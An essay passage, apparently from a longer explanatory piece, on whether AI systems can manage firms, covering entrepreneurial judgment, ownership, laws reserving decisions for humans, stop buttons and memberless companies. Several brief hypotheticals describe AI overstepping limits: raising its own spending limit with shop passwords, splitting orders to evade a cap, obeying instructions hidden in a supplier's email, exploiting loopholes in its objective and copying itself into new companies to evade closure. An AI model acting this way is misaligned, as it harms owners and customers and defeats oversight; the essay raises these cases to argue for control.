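Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues replied in *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty* (2024), a commentary that argues for the claim in its title. One reason to rethink the concept is that it can be used to explain away any success by AI. If an AI system does well at a decision that economists used to call uncertain, a defender of human judgment can say that the decision must have involved only risk. If that answer is always available, no result could count against the claim that uncertain decisions need human judgment.

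### The entrepreneur of the gaps

*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) makes this complaint. Its title adapts "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained, so that God's role shrinks with each discovery. The paper takes steps to make the question of whether AI can show entrepreneurial judgment testable. It concludes that, by any testable standard, the claim that AI cannot show such judgment is already being refuted.

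The paper argues partly that judgment is closely related to search as the economist George Stigler described it. In his theory, people look for information until further search would cost more than it is likely to be worth. The paper also compares the design of language models to constrained maximisation, which means finding the best option within given limits. If judgment is mostly search, cheap computing should supply a lot of it.

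Many Austrian economists would resist that step. Foss and Klein quote an illustration contrasting Stigler's searcher with the alert entrepreneur described by the Austrian economist Israel Kirzner. The searcher goes through attics for a sketch that the family thinks might be by Lautrec. Kirzner's entrepreneur glances at the pictures in someone's house and notices a Lautrec that has hung there for years. Researchers could test whether AI can do this too, for example by giving a system the accounts and stock lists of fifty shops, without telling it what to look for, and seeing whether it finds opportunities that experienced shopkeepers missed.

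Such tests are hard to agree on while the theory remains vague about what judgment is. Rapp (2022), in *From Knightian uncertainty to real‐structuredness*, says that the theory has left judgment "virtually a black box", explaining more about its effects than about what it consists of. *Are Language Models Intelligent Enough for Entrepreneurial Work?* offers a way around this by testing separate entrepreneurial tasks. Its two studies, on writing persuasive stories about new ventures, found that a language model could competently combine the techniques experts use. Founders need to win over backers, but a persuasive story does not show that a business is worth backing.

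*Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?*, in the Journal of Management Studies, argues that generative AI has ended the shortage of new business ideas, and that the difficulty now is telling real opportunities from hallucinated ones. An AI system could try to do that too, but a few decisions would be weak evidence of how good it was. Suppose 30% of new product lines succeed when picked at random and 50% when picked with skill. After five picks, a person with no skill has a 16% chance of at least three successes, against 50% for a skilled person. After 100 independent picks, the chance of at least 40 successes is about 2% without skill and 98% with it. A shopkeeper might make five such decisions in ten years, while an AI system used by hundreds of shops could make 100 in a month. It may therefore be easier to find out whether an AI has good judgment than whether a person does.

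Knight also argued, in a passage that Foss and Klein quote, that once a record is long enough to show what someone's judgment is worth, employers can pay a wage for it and it no longer earns profit. A long run of good decisions would therefore not make the AI an entrepreneur in Knight's sense, but it would let owners buy good judgment at a known price, at least for decisions like those in the record. Foss and Klein's explanation of why entrepreneurs must own assets depends on nobody being able to buy judgment.

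Klein's side can answer with the example of Chigurh's coin. Even if the AI picks product lines better than any shopkeeper, its judgment is still derived, because somebody chose to use it, gave it money to spend and can take that money back. This is a fair reply, but it defends the owner's position by giving up the claim about ability. That claim may hold for some systems and decisions but not others, so it is a poor basis for a permanent rule.

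### Can AI bear a loss?

Knight argued that only someone who has wealth, or the ability to produce it, can bear uncertainty for other people. If someone owns nothing, their promise to pay the staff whatever happens is worth little. An AI manager usually has no savings to pledge, and the money its work earns goes to the shop's owner or the system's vendor.

That depends on law and contracts, which can change. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, treats legal personhood as a precondition for AI management, and says that personhood itself has legal and technological preconditions. The law already lets companies, which are not human, own property. Suppose it also let an AI manager hold an account that received 10% of what the shop's owner would otherwise keep, and that paid first when the shop lost money. After six years like the good one, the account would hold $15,000, exactly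 the loss in the bad one. A vendor could offer much the same protection without any new law by putting up its own money as a bond.

The account would protect the owner, but it might not make the AI careful. A person who could lose her savings has a reason to check the figures twice, but an AI system may have no such reason unless its designers give it one. Still, firms employ salaried managers, who usually have little of their own money at stake. AI's lack of wealth explains why somebody else has to cover its losses at present, but it does not show that AI cannot manage. Nor does it show that a person has to cover those losses, since an insurance company could.

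### What the word "owner" settles

The remaining claim is that the owner is whoever can appoint the manager, limit the manager's authority and take it back, no matter how capable the manager is. An owner who accepts everything an AI system proposes still has formal authority and can later change her mind.

This follows from what "owner" means, so no discovery about AI could refute it. For the same reason, it does not imply that the owner must be human. It remains true if a charity or another company owns the shop. If the law let an AI system own the shop, the system would hold the residual rights, and its judgment would be original by this definition. Klein would need another argument against companies with no human owner, such as his view that AI cannot choose ends.

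The definition also doesn't guarantee that owners keep control in practice, because when Klein says that an agent cannot widen its own authority, he means that it has no right to. A manager who takes extra pay from the till without permission breaks his contract but still gets the money. An AI system with the shop's passwords might likewise be able to raise its own spending limit, and only technical restrictions would stop it.

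The definition also does not require the owner to think very hard. She could ask one AI system to choose another as manager. By Knight's reasoning, she would still hold the final judgment because she would be responsible for choosing the first system, even if she had only clicked on the most popular one.

### The profit decision

Klein's claim about ends matters most when a firm decides what to aim for. Knight otherwise supports Klein's view, but he thought that business has only one end, making money, and that people settle on it before they found the firm. Every later choice is then about means. If he was right, an AI manager told to make money would have no ends left to choose, and Klein's objection would matter little in most firms.

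However, many owners want more than money. Dorobat, McCaffrey and Topan (2024) describe entrepreneurs weighing monetary profit against "psychic" profit, the other satisfaction they get from a business. Suppose opening on Sundays would earn the shop another $6,000 a year, but the owner would rather spend the day with her family. An AI system can estimate the $6,000 and might guess her preference from her past choices. But even with better forecasting, whether the guess is right would still depend on what she wants, so she needs to set the aim or at least be able to correct it.

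The residual rights determine who gets the surplus. The owner can share it with her staff, and could share it with the AI's account if the law allowed. She could even let the AI decide how much to share each year, but the AI would be giving away her money with her permission.

### The spending decision

The argument about losses is strongest here, because the right amount to spend depends on who will pay if things go wrong. Suppose a second shop costs $80,000 to open, with an even chance that it is then worth $200,000 and an even chance that it is worth nothing. The expected gain is $20,000. An owner with $100,000 would end up with either $220,000 or $20,000. Economists often represent caution by valuing the logarithm of wealth, which makes an even gamble worth the square root of the two outcomes multiplied together:

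√(220,000 × 20,000) ≈ 66,000

That is less than the $100,000 she already has, so she should refuse. An owner with $1 million would end up with $1,120,000 or $920,000. By the same formula, the gamble is worth about $1,015,000 to him, so he should accept.

An AI manager that had only the shop's accounts could not tell these owners apart. If it also had each owner's wealth and attitude to risk, it could work out the right answer for both. So the argument is a reason for owners to decide how much they are prepared to lose, but not to approve every purchase.

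Lenders may also have a say. Knight observed that promises of a fixed return are seldom completely safe, so lenders bear some of the risk and often insist on some control. A bank that lends the $80,000 might want its own limits on what the AI can do with the money.

Limits can block good decisions as well as bad ones, as Foss and Klein's discussion of employees suggests. A weekly cap on new purchases would prevent a ruinous order, but it would also stop the AI from buying a bankrupt competitor's stock at a quarter of the usual price if the offer closed before the owner could reply. Under their theory, the owner has the right to choose between these dangers, but the theory does not specify where she should set the cap.

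### The continuation decision

The definition of ownership applies most directly when a firm decides whether to keep its manager. A manager whom nobody could dismiss would hold one of the owner's main rights. Rhee recommends that owners who use AI managers monitor them closely, keep the power to remove them, and write fiduciary duties to act in the owners' interests into the contract.

An owner can still delegate much of this decision. She could tell the AI manager to drop any supplier that delivers late three times, or to close the shop once its losses reach $50,000. The AI would then close the shop under a rule that she wrote and could have cancelled. She could also pay a different vendor for a system that assesses the AI manager each year and recommends whether to keep it.

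The owner may lack the knowledge to use her right well, because she often has to rely on the manager's own estimates, as she probably did in the shop's bad year. Klein raises a wider version of this problem in the Baylor University article. People develop judgment by making decisions and seeing how they turn out, so if AI takes over the routine decisions, fewer people will develop it. He wants firms to keep giving employees real decisions to make.

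That would cost money wherever the AI is cheaper. In the earlier example of a chain with twenty shops, keeping a human manager in one of them would cost the owner about $48,000 more a year, including that shop's share of the AI's setup cost, which the other nineteen would have to cover. In return, she would have a shop to compare with the others and someone who still knew how to run one.

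## The view that a human must be answerable and able to stop the firm

Some critics of AI management would want a human in charge even if an AI system ran the firm better than any person could. If the system does harm, they want there to be a person whom the victims can sue and a court can question and punish. They also want that person to be able to halt the system.

The first of these points is that nobody can hold a computer accountable, so a computer must never make a management decision. It appears on a slide usually attributed to a 1979 IBM training course. Suppose a shop's AI manager misses a food recall and customers fall ill. A court cannot fine the system, which owns nothing, or send it to prison. The system may give an account of what it did, but nobody can charge it with perjury if the account is false. If the owner says she never touched the stock orders, and the vendor says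 the owner chose the settings, the customers may struggle to find anyone answerable for the harm.

Legislators have acted on this concern mainly in two areas, company direction and the treatment of workers.

### Who may direct a company

Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The board's committees consist of directors, so their members are human too. Since the board declares dividends, directs the business and has to approve a dissolution, the rule puts humans in charge of decisions about profit, spending and whether the firm continues.

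Delaware has no matching rule for officers such as the chief executive. Section 142 leaves their titles and duties to the bylaws or the board. But it mentions vacancies caused by an officer's death, so a court might well conclude that officers have to be people. Even then, a board could give an AI system the chief executive's work without the title.

The statute requires little effort from the human directors. They can act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing or electronically. A director can arrange a consent up to 60 days ahead, to take effect when some event happens, as long as she can revoke it until then. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, its staff or carefully chosen experts. The section describes those experts as persons, so it is unclear how far this protection covers a director who relies on an AI system's advice.

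In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent because they had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without seeing the relevant documents. The state legislature responded by allowing companies to exempt directors from paying damages for careless decisions made in good faith. A director who approves an AI system's plan without reading it may therefore breach her duty without owing shareholders damages.

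British law requires fewer humans, since section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) requires at least one director to be a natural person but allows the others to be companies. If a company has no human director, the government can order it to appoint one and set a deadline of one to three months. If the company does not comply, it and every officer at fault commit an offence. Section 156A would require all directors to be human, with some exceptions, but as of August 2026 ministers had brought it into force only for limited purposes.

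Section 173 of the same Act requires directors to exercise independent judgment, so a human director who signs whatever an AI system proposes is probably breaking the law. But her independent judgment may have little effect. On a board of five with four corporate directors, the only human can be outvoted every time, and nothing in section 155 prevents an AI system from working out how the other four should vote.

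Some American legislators want to exclude AI systems by name. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company or partnership, and would make any such appointment void. The owner of a small shop could not appoint an AI system as her manager, even if she kept all three big decisions for herself. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a system that ordered the stock and wrote the rota without holding a title.

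Under the Ohio bill, an AI system also could not own property or bear liability. Its owner or user would be responsible for any harm it caused, and its developer might also be liable if a defect caused the harm. Owners would have to supervise any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and could not escape liability merely because someone had labelled the system "aligned". The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* was still in committee in April 2026, according to its record.

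A 2025 Missouri House bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, contained the same bar on AI officers, directors and managers. In September 2026, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel announced a bill on criminal law. According to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, it would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability.

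### Who may dismiss a worker

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders and taxi drivers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts their number at about 43 million and describes companies using algorithms to hire, pay and dismiss them. Under Article 10(5) of the directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account "shall be taken by a human being" (official text, EUR-Lex).

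A supervisor who clicked "confirm" on 200 suspensions an hour might satisfy those words alone, but the directive's other articles make that risky for the platform. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and a substantiated reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation. The directive also requires platforms to have enough trained overseers with authority to override their systems, and it protects those overseers from dismissal for doing that job. Without that protection, an overseer might keep agreeing with the system for the sake of her career. Fines can reach the same maximum as under EU data protection law, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

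Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three countries the day before, namely Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so most of Europe's platform workers cannot yet rely on Article 10(5). The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

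An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers far more people. In force since 2018, it gives individuals a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious, such as losing a job. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then the firm must let the person contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

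A firm might try to get around the word "solely" by adding a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. A firm whose managers almost always follow a dismissal score could face the same argument.

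The EU's AI Act classes systems for hiring, promoting and dismissing workers as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that a person can disregard or reverse their output, and can stop them safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the firms using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Nobody has to approve each decision beforehand. These duties were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems used in employment.

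California passed a rule on dismissals at the second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) in October 2025, complaining, according to HR Dive, that it put "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He signed a successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. In the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's union federation, welcomed the new law and three related ones as a way to "ensure human oversight over this technology". No other American state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

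The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, starting 1 July 2027. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision, and cannot use the system's output if the human is unable to do so. The rule takes effect almost a year after an AI manager dismissed a shop worker in San Francisco, a case covered in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026).

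The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data that the system used. If a faulty clock records that an employee arrived late, the system and the reviewer can both make the same mistake. The version of the bill before the California Legislature in June 2026 required an "independent investigation", but the final law does not include those words.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes five hours at $60 an hour, it costs $300, so an employer that considered only the penalty would save money by skipping the review unless the chance of having to pay exceeded 60%. Other parts of the law make skipping the review riskier. Once a claimant shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The law also allows claims for punitive damages and legal fees, which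 could cost far more than $500.

| Rule | Decision reserved to a human | What the human must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, section 141(b) | All three, at board level | Vote; courts also expect directors to inform themselves | In force |
| UK, section 155 | All three, but corporate directors can share them | Exercise independent judgment (section 173) | In force |
| Ohio HB 469 | All three, plus management | Supervise the system | A bill, in committee in April |
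| Platform Work Directive | Continuation of a worker's contract or account | Take the decision; the platform must justify it | Four countries met the deadline |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Continuation of a job, and other serious decisions about individuals | Carry out a real review where the article requires one | In force |
| EU AI Act | None outright | Oversee the system and be able to override or stop it | Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 |
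| California SB 947 | Continuation of a job, and discipline | Corroborate, possibly from the same data | Applies from July 2027 |

The rules about workers let machines make most of an owner's decisions. An AI system could commit $80,000 to a second shop, drop a supplier or decide to close a branch without breaching these rules, as long as people properly handled any resulting dismissals. Only the rules about directors reserve profit and spending decisions for people, and a board that wants to can fairly easily sign those decisions without reading them.

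### The power to stop

A person who can stop the system may prevent harm, whereas lawsuits and punishment usually come after it. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be under someone else's influence (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web, October 2026). He wants companies to always have someone authorised and able to stop a model mid-task.

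Nadella's comparison does not depend on AI being a poor manager. A bank may require a second signature from its best trader, because a thief who steals that trader's password can do more damage than one who steals a clerk's. An AI manager is similarly vulnerable if someone can hide instructions in a supplier's email, and it could place hundreds of orders before anyone checked them.

A human's power to stop an AI system works better if the system does not resist. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can only complete it by getting round the rules. An AI manager that followed the code would leave a shelf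 empty rather than exceed its weekly spending limit, even if it could split a large order into small ones without being noticed. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027, so it is too early to know how well models will follow it.

Stopping a system also takes less knowledge than running the business. The shop described earlier took in $400,000 in its good year, or about $1,100 a day. Suppose the owner suspects that her AI manager has missed a recall that could do $20 million of harm, and that closing for a day would prevent it. Closing is worth it if the chance that she is right is above about 1 in 18,000. She can make that decision well even if the AI is much better at choosing stock and setting prices.

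She still has to notice that something may be wrong, and if she first hears of the problem from a hospital, the stop button comes too late to prevent that harm. A false alarm that closed twenty such shops would cost about $22,000 a day in lost sales, and after a few of those she might hesitate when the danger was real. In some businesses a sudden halt could itself hurt people, for example if the system was arranging insulin deliveries. Switching off an AI manager also does not cancel the contracts it has already made.

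An automatic cut-off can act faster than a person, which weakens the case for giving a human a stop button. A program could block any order above a set amount, or close the tills when a recall notice arrives. Supporters of human control can accept this and still want a person to set the limits and decide when the system may restart. That is a much smaller job than watching the system all day, and it is similar to how owners already decide whether to let a manager continue.

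### The human who takes the blame

A law can name someone as responsible without giving them real control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

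In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. American accident investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers, whose job was to sit for hours watching for the rare moments when they had to intervene.

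Suppose a firm hires someone to approve an AI manager's decisions, and the law makes her pay $200,000 if the system does serious harm, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. Her expected penalty is $4,000 a year. If 20 hours of careful checking would halve the risk, checking would save her an expected $2,000, or $100 an hour. But if she has no time to check, or no access to the system's records, the penalty cannot change what she does. She will probably ask for at least $4,000 more in annual pay to take the blame, and the risk of harm will still be 2%.

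People who want an answerable human can reply that the law should place blame on those who control the system. The Platform Work Directive goes some way towards this by requiring that overseers have training, authority and protection from dismissal. A legislature could also penalise the directors, who can change the system or stop using it, rather than the junior reviewer. If nobody in the firm can control the system, supporters of this view can say that the firm should not use it.

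If the AI really is the better manager, accepting that last reply means accepting more harm. Suppose a human manager misses a serious recall once in 500 years of running a shop and the AI once in 1,000. If each miss does $20 million of harm, insisting on the human manager adds $20,000 a year to the expected harm in each shop. Customers might prefer the lower risk to having a person to blame. Supporters can avoid this added harm by letting the AI manage under a human who can overrule it, but only if the human does not make its decisions worse, which experiments could test.

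### Companies and insurers

Liability can fall on a company instead of a human. The Platform Work Directive's fines apply to platforms, and under the Ohio bill the "owner" responsible for an AI system's harm can be a corporation. Victims often prefer to sue a company because it usually has more money than its staff.

The company that owns the shop may have too little money to compensate victims. If it has assets of $100,000 and the missed recall does $20 million of damage, the victims recover half a cent for each dollar they lost, since shareholders normally risk only what they invested. The Ohio bill would let victims pursue a parent company that had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages. Compulsory insurance would be simpler. It would cost at least as much as the expected harm, which was $20,000 or $100,000 a year per shop at the two failure rates considered earlier.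 An insurer covering thousands of shops would learn which figure was more accurate long before a single owner could, and it could refuse to cover a system that nobody could stop.

Insurance therefore provides much of what this view requires, but it cannot replace criminal punishment. A company cannot go to prison, and its shareholders bear any fine, while the executive who approved the system may have left with a bonus. An insurer is also poorly placed to explain a decision to the person harmed by it. The Platform Work Directive separately requires each platform to provide a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons behind a decision. The contact person has to know enough to answer questions, but someone else can pay the compensation.

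Both company liability and insurance depend on finding an owner. Fagan considers software that keeps trading after the record of its owner has disappeared or its owner has deliberately hidden. One example is a program that prepares simple tax returns for a fee. If the authorities cannot trace its owner, its income may escape tax, and it can then undercut competitors that pay. Fagan would give such software to whoever first gains access to it and takes custody, with a bounty from the government or a charity if it is worth too little to attract anyone. The new owner would pay the tax and could presumably answer for later harm. But that owner could be a company, and some legal scholars think American law already permits a company with no members.

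## The view that firms can run without human principals

In 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a company with no members. If the law allows it, software could decide what profit such a firm seeks, how much it spends and whether it stays open, and no person inside the firm would have the right to intervene. A firm like this could be legal and still be a bad business, so people who expect such firms to matter also have to show that they would be efficient, or that competition would push other firms to copy them.

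### How to leave a company without members

Bayern's construction uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a common American form of business. Lawyers call its owners members. They can arrange its internal affairs largely as they like, in a contract known as the operating agreement. Software cannot own property or sign a contract in its own right, but an LLC can. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Bayern therefore suggested putting software in control of an LLC, and in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) he set out the method in four steps:

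1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. She transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the company.
4. She resigns, and nobody replaces her.

The company can still rent a shop, hire a cleaner and sue a supplier. The software can be simple. Bayern's example is a program that runs vending machines and pays people in Bitcoin to install and refill them.

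Lawyers disagree mostly about the founder's resignation. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern points out that the 90-day rule is not on the statute's list of rules an operating agreement cannot change, so the founder could use the agreement to override it. Fagan finds this reading plausible but thinks companies without human managers are probably still unlawful.

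Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objects that New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company with no members is no longer an LLC. He also expects courts to reject a memberless LLC as absurd. Bayern replies that the same New York statute provides for periods when an LLC has no members, and that Virginia lets an LLC start without members. Legislators had clearly thought about memberless companies, but they seem to have had temporary gaps in mind, such as the weeks between a parent's death and the children's decision to join the family company. A court could accept a company that temporarily lacks an owner and still reject one that its founder designed never to have one.

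Bayern also has a way round the objection. The founder can set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then resign from both. Each company then has a member, though no human belongs to either. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that a company can lawfully have no members but accepts that this pairing would work. Alternatively, the founder could recruit 1,000 members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to vote against everything. At most 980 could then vote in favour, so the members could not use their formal authority over the software.

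Corporations seem harder to run without people, because Delaware requires directors to be human. But LoPucki argues that a Delaware corporation need not have directors, since the law lets its certificate of incorporation provide for another form of management. He tested this by registering BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate says that it has no board and that BA 230 LLC manages it. The state's filing office granted the charter, but a judge might rule differently.

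Bayern thinks judges would probably encounter a company without human principals only after it had been trading for some time. Suppose it buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours sue when the house is worth $390,000. Bayern asks who has been wronged, and whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money too. The example is a good argument for leaving the sale alone but a weaker one for letting the company continue, since a court could order it to sell the house and wind up its affairs.

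### Can the law refuse?

American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so one permissive state may be enough to allow companies without human principals. Bayern (2019) concluded on the University of Oxford's law blog that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent them.

Some states have been moving towards allowing such firms. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several had changed their laws to accommodate businesses that run entirely on computer code. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that Delaware is considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies as a test. Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, describes what is apparently the same plan and says that it would still require one human.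 The plan would therefore go further than most laws in replacing managers, but not as far as Bayern's company.

Other states have gone the opposite way. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, examines laws against AI personhood in Idaho and Utah. These laws may not cover Bayern's company, because the legal person is the LLC and the software is only its property. The Ohio bill would come closer to stopping it, because it would bar AI systems from managing any company.

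LoPucki, who thinks these companies are dangerous, doubts that governments can keep them out. States earn money by registering companies, and in the mid-2000s these fees and taxes supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A company facing a ban can also move. If ten states each have a 90% chance of banning it, and they decide independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will not. Governments also may not know which companies to ban. When LoPucki was writing, most American states did not ask who controlled a new company. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States.

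A willing state can register a company without human principals, but it cannot supply the bank account and rented premises that a shop needs. A shop often needs a local licence too, so the authorities where it trades have several chances to ask which human is in charge. A program that sells online storage for Bitcoin needs much less from others. Refusing to recognise companies without human principals is therefore likely to work better against shops than against online services.

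### When a machine can compute the decision

Fagan's point that discretion is worth less when a machine can compute the right decision also affects the law. Managers owe their company duties of care and loyalty because they might use their discretion badly or selfishly, so these duties matter less when managers have less discretion. Fagan expects these managers to become more like trustees, whose main job is to protect property, and expects trust law to take over part of company law's role. Directors who oversee tax software might eventually have to do little more than check that it is up to date, because they could rely on its calculations as people rely on a pocket calculator's.

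Fagan does not think machines can yet compute every decision a company has to make, and notes that no corporation has eliminated managerial discretion. Owners might instead split off the parts a machine can handle. One of his examples is a newsletter that collects articles from the web, emails them to subscribers and takes their payments.

Although Fagan thinks such businesses could run with little or no oversight, he insists that they need owners. He imagines a company, Parent, Inc., that tells an AI system to generate profit. Without asking, the system sets up a second company, Orphan, Inc., to sell medical software based on discoveries that belong to Parent. Fagan would give Orphan to Parent under the principle of accession, by which the owner of a cow also owns her calf.

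His main reason is investment. Suppose an AI system costs $90,000 to build and will earn $100,000, including $20,000 from businesses it starts without being asked. Parent will build the system if it can keep all the earnings, but not if those businesses belong to nobody, because it would then receive only $80,000.

Fagan proposes applying the rule of first possession described earlier to software that nobody can trace to an owner. If the software sits on one firm's private servers, however, he thinks that firm should own it. He considers letting AI systems own themselves but thinks this would leave the problem unsolved, because a system could hide its income and debts in copies that nobody could trace back to it. So even if machines made almost every decision, his proposal would still require an owner to collect the profit, pay the tax and answer for harm.

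### Would it be efficient?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a strong case for automated management in his 2025 essay *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like*. He argues that people pay too much attention to how intelligent AI systems might become and too little to the fact that firms can copy them. An excellent human manager can work in only one place, and much of what she knows is hard to teach. A firm could copy an AI manager, with everything it has learned, to every branch for the price of the computing power. If the manager of one of twenty shops finds a change that earns the shop an extra $5,000 a year, and the other nineteen would gain as much from it, copying it to them immediately is worth another $95,000 a year.

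Patel also expects firms to become more centralised. A central AI system could take in far more of what each branch is doing than a human chief executive, who reads summaries of other people's summaries, and it could direct the branches through copies of itself.

But even a copy can pursue the wrong aim. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that designers may give a system an imperfect objective, which it may then score well on by exploiting loopholes. A small misunderstanding can also spread along a chain of systems if each follows its instructions without checking them. They also think that, where mistakes have very serious consequences, checking an AI system's work could be so expensive that a human would be cheaper.

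Patel's large, centralised firms would not necessarily outcompete smaller ones. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey written for economists, treats the effect of AI agents on organisations as an open question. AI could make firms bigger by making it easier to coordinate many branches, or smaller if AI agents can find suppliers and agree contracts so cheaply that a firm has less reason to do the work itself.

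A human owner could have every advantage described in Patel's essay. She could copy her AI manager into twenty shops and still decide how much to spend and when to close them. The case for having no human principal needs some benefit that comes from removing the owner.

Bayern suggests one advantage: a company with no owner could charge less because it does not have to make a profit. He compares it to a nonprofit that needs very little supervision. LoPucki adds that charities often ignore their donors' instructions, so a donor might trust software more. That is an advantage for someone who wants to fund one clearly defined purpose for a long time, but few businesses have such a purpose.

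The small shop shows why lower prices are harder to achieve than they seem. In its good year it took in $400,000 and its owner kept $25,000. Without an owner, it could have cut prices by about 6% and broken even on the same sales. But at those prices its loss in the bad year would have grown from $15,000 to $37,500, with no owner to cover it. If good and bad years are equally common, the shop makes an average of only $5,000 a year at its original prices, which is what the owner could have earned by lending out her $100,000 at 5%. So there is nothing to pass on to customers unless somebody supplies the money for less than it could earn elsewhere.

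### Who pays to start it, and who pays for the damage

Some people might fund such a firm. Bayern mentions programmers who enjoy the challenge and customers who would contribute to get a cheaper service. LoPucki lists motives including philanthropy, curiosity, terrorism and the wish to avoid liability. But most businesses need more money than enthusiasts will give.

Suppose a bank lends an ownerless shop the whole $100,000 for a year. The shop has a 10% chance of failing, in which case the bank would recover only $20,000 from the stock. To earn as much on average as it would from a safe loan at 5%, the bank has to charge about 14%. Much of that interest is the reward for risk that an owner would have received. Like the lenders Knight described, the bank would also want some control, perhaps a spending limit and the right to close the shop if losses mounted. It would then be making two of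 an owner's most important decisions.

As described earlier, a company can do its victims far more harm than it can pay for. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that this can also make the company careless. Suppose again that the shop has $100,000 in assets, and that each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a recall and doing $20 million of harm. A check costing $5,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing $10,000 of expected harm a year. But the shop can lose at most $100,000, so the check saves it an average of only $50 a year. If its software considers only the shop's money, it will skip the check.

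A human owner with limited liability has the same financial incentive, but she may also fear prison or disgrace and not want to poison her customers. LoPucki argues that an algorithm with no human controller would lack these restraints unless someone programmed them in. It could also copy itself into a new company in another state, so closing the first one would achieve little.

The founder might still be liable. Bayern notes that an LLC does not shield people from liability for their own wrongs, so a victim could sue someone who carelessly released a dangerous system. LoPucki is less confident that founders would be held responsible for what the system does afterward. A founder who gave the software a general goal and then gave up control may not have intended any particular crime, and prosecutors might be unable to prove such intent.

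Bayern would let states set conditions for these companies, including a yearly fee, an electronic address for lawsuits, and payment of any court-awarded damages. Under the last condition, a company that failed to pay would close, but the missing $19.9 million would remain unpaid. Compulsory insurance could cover that amount, and the insurer would have good reason to require the $5,000 check.

### Would competition force owners out?

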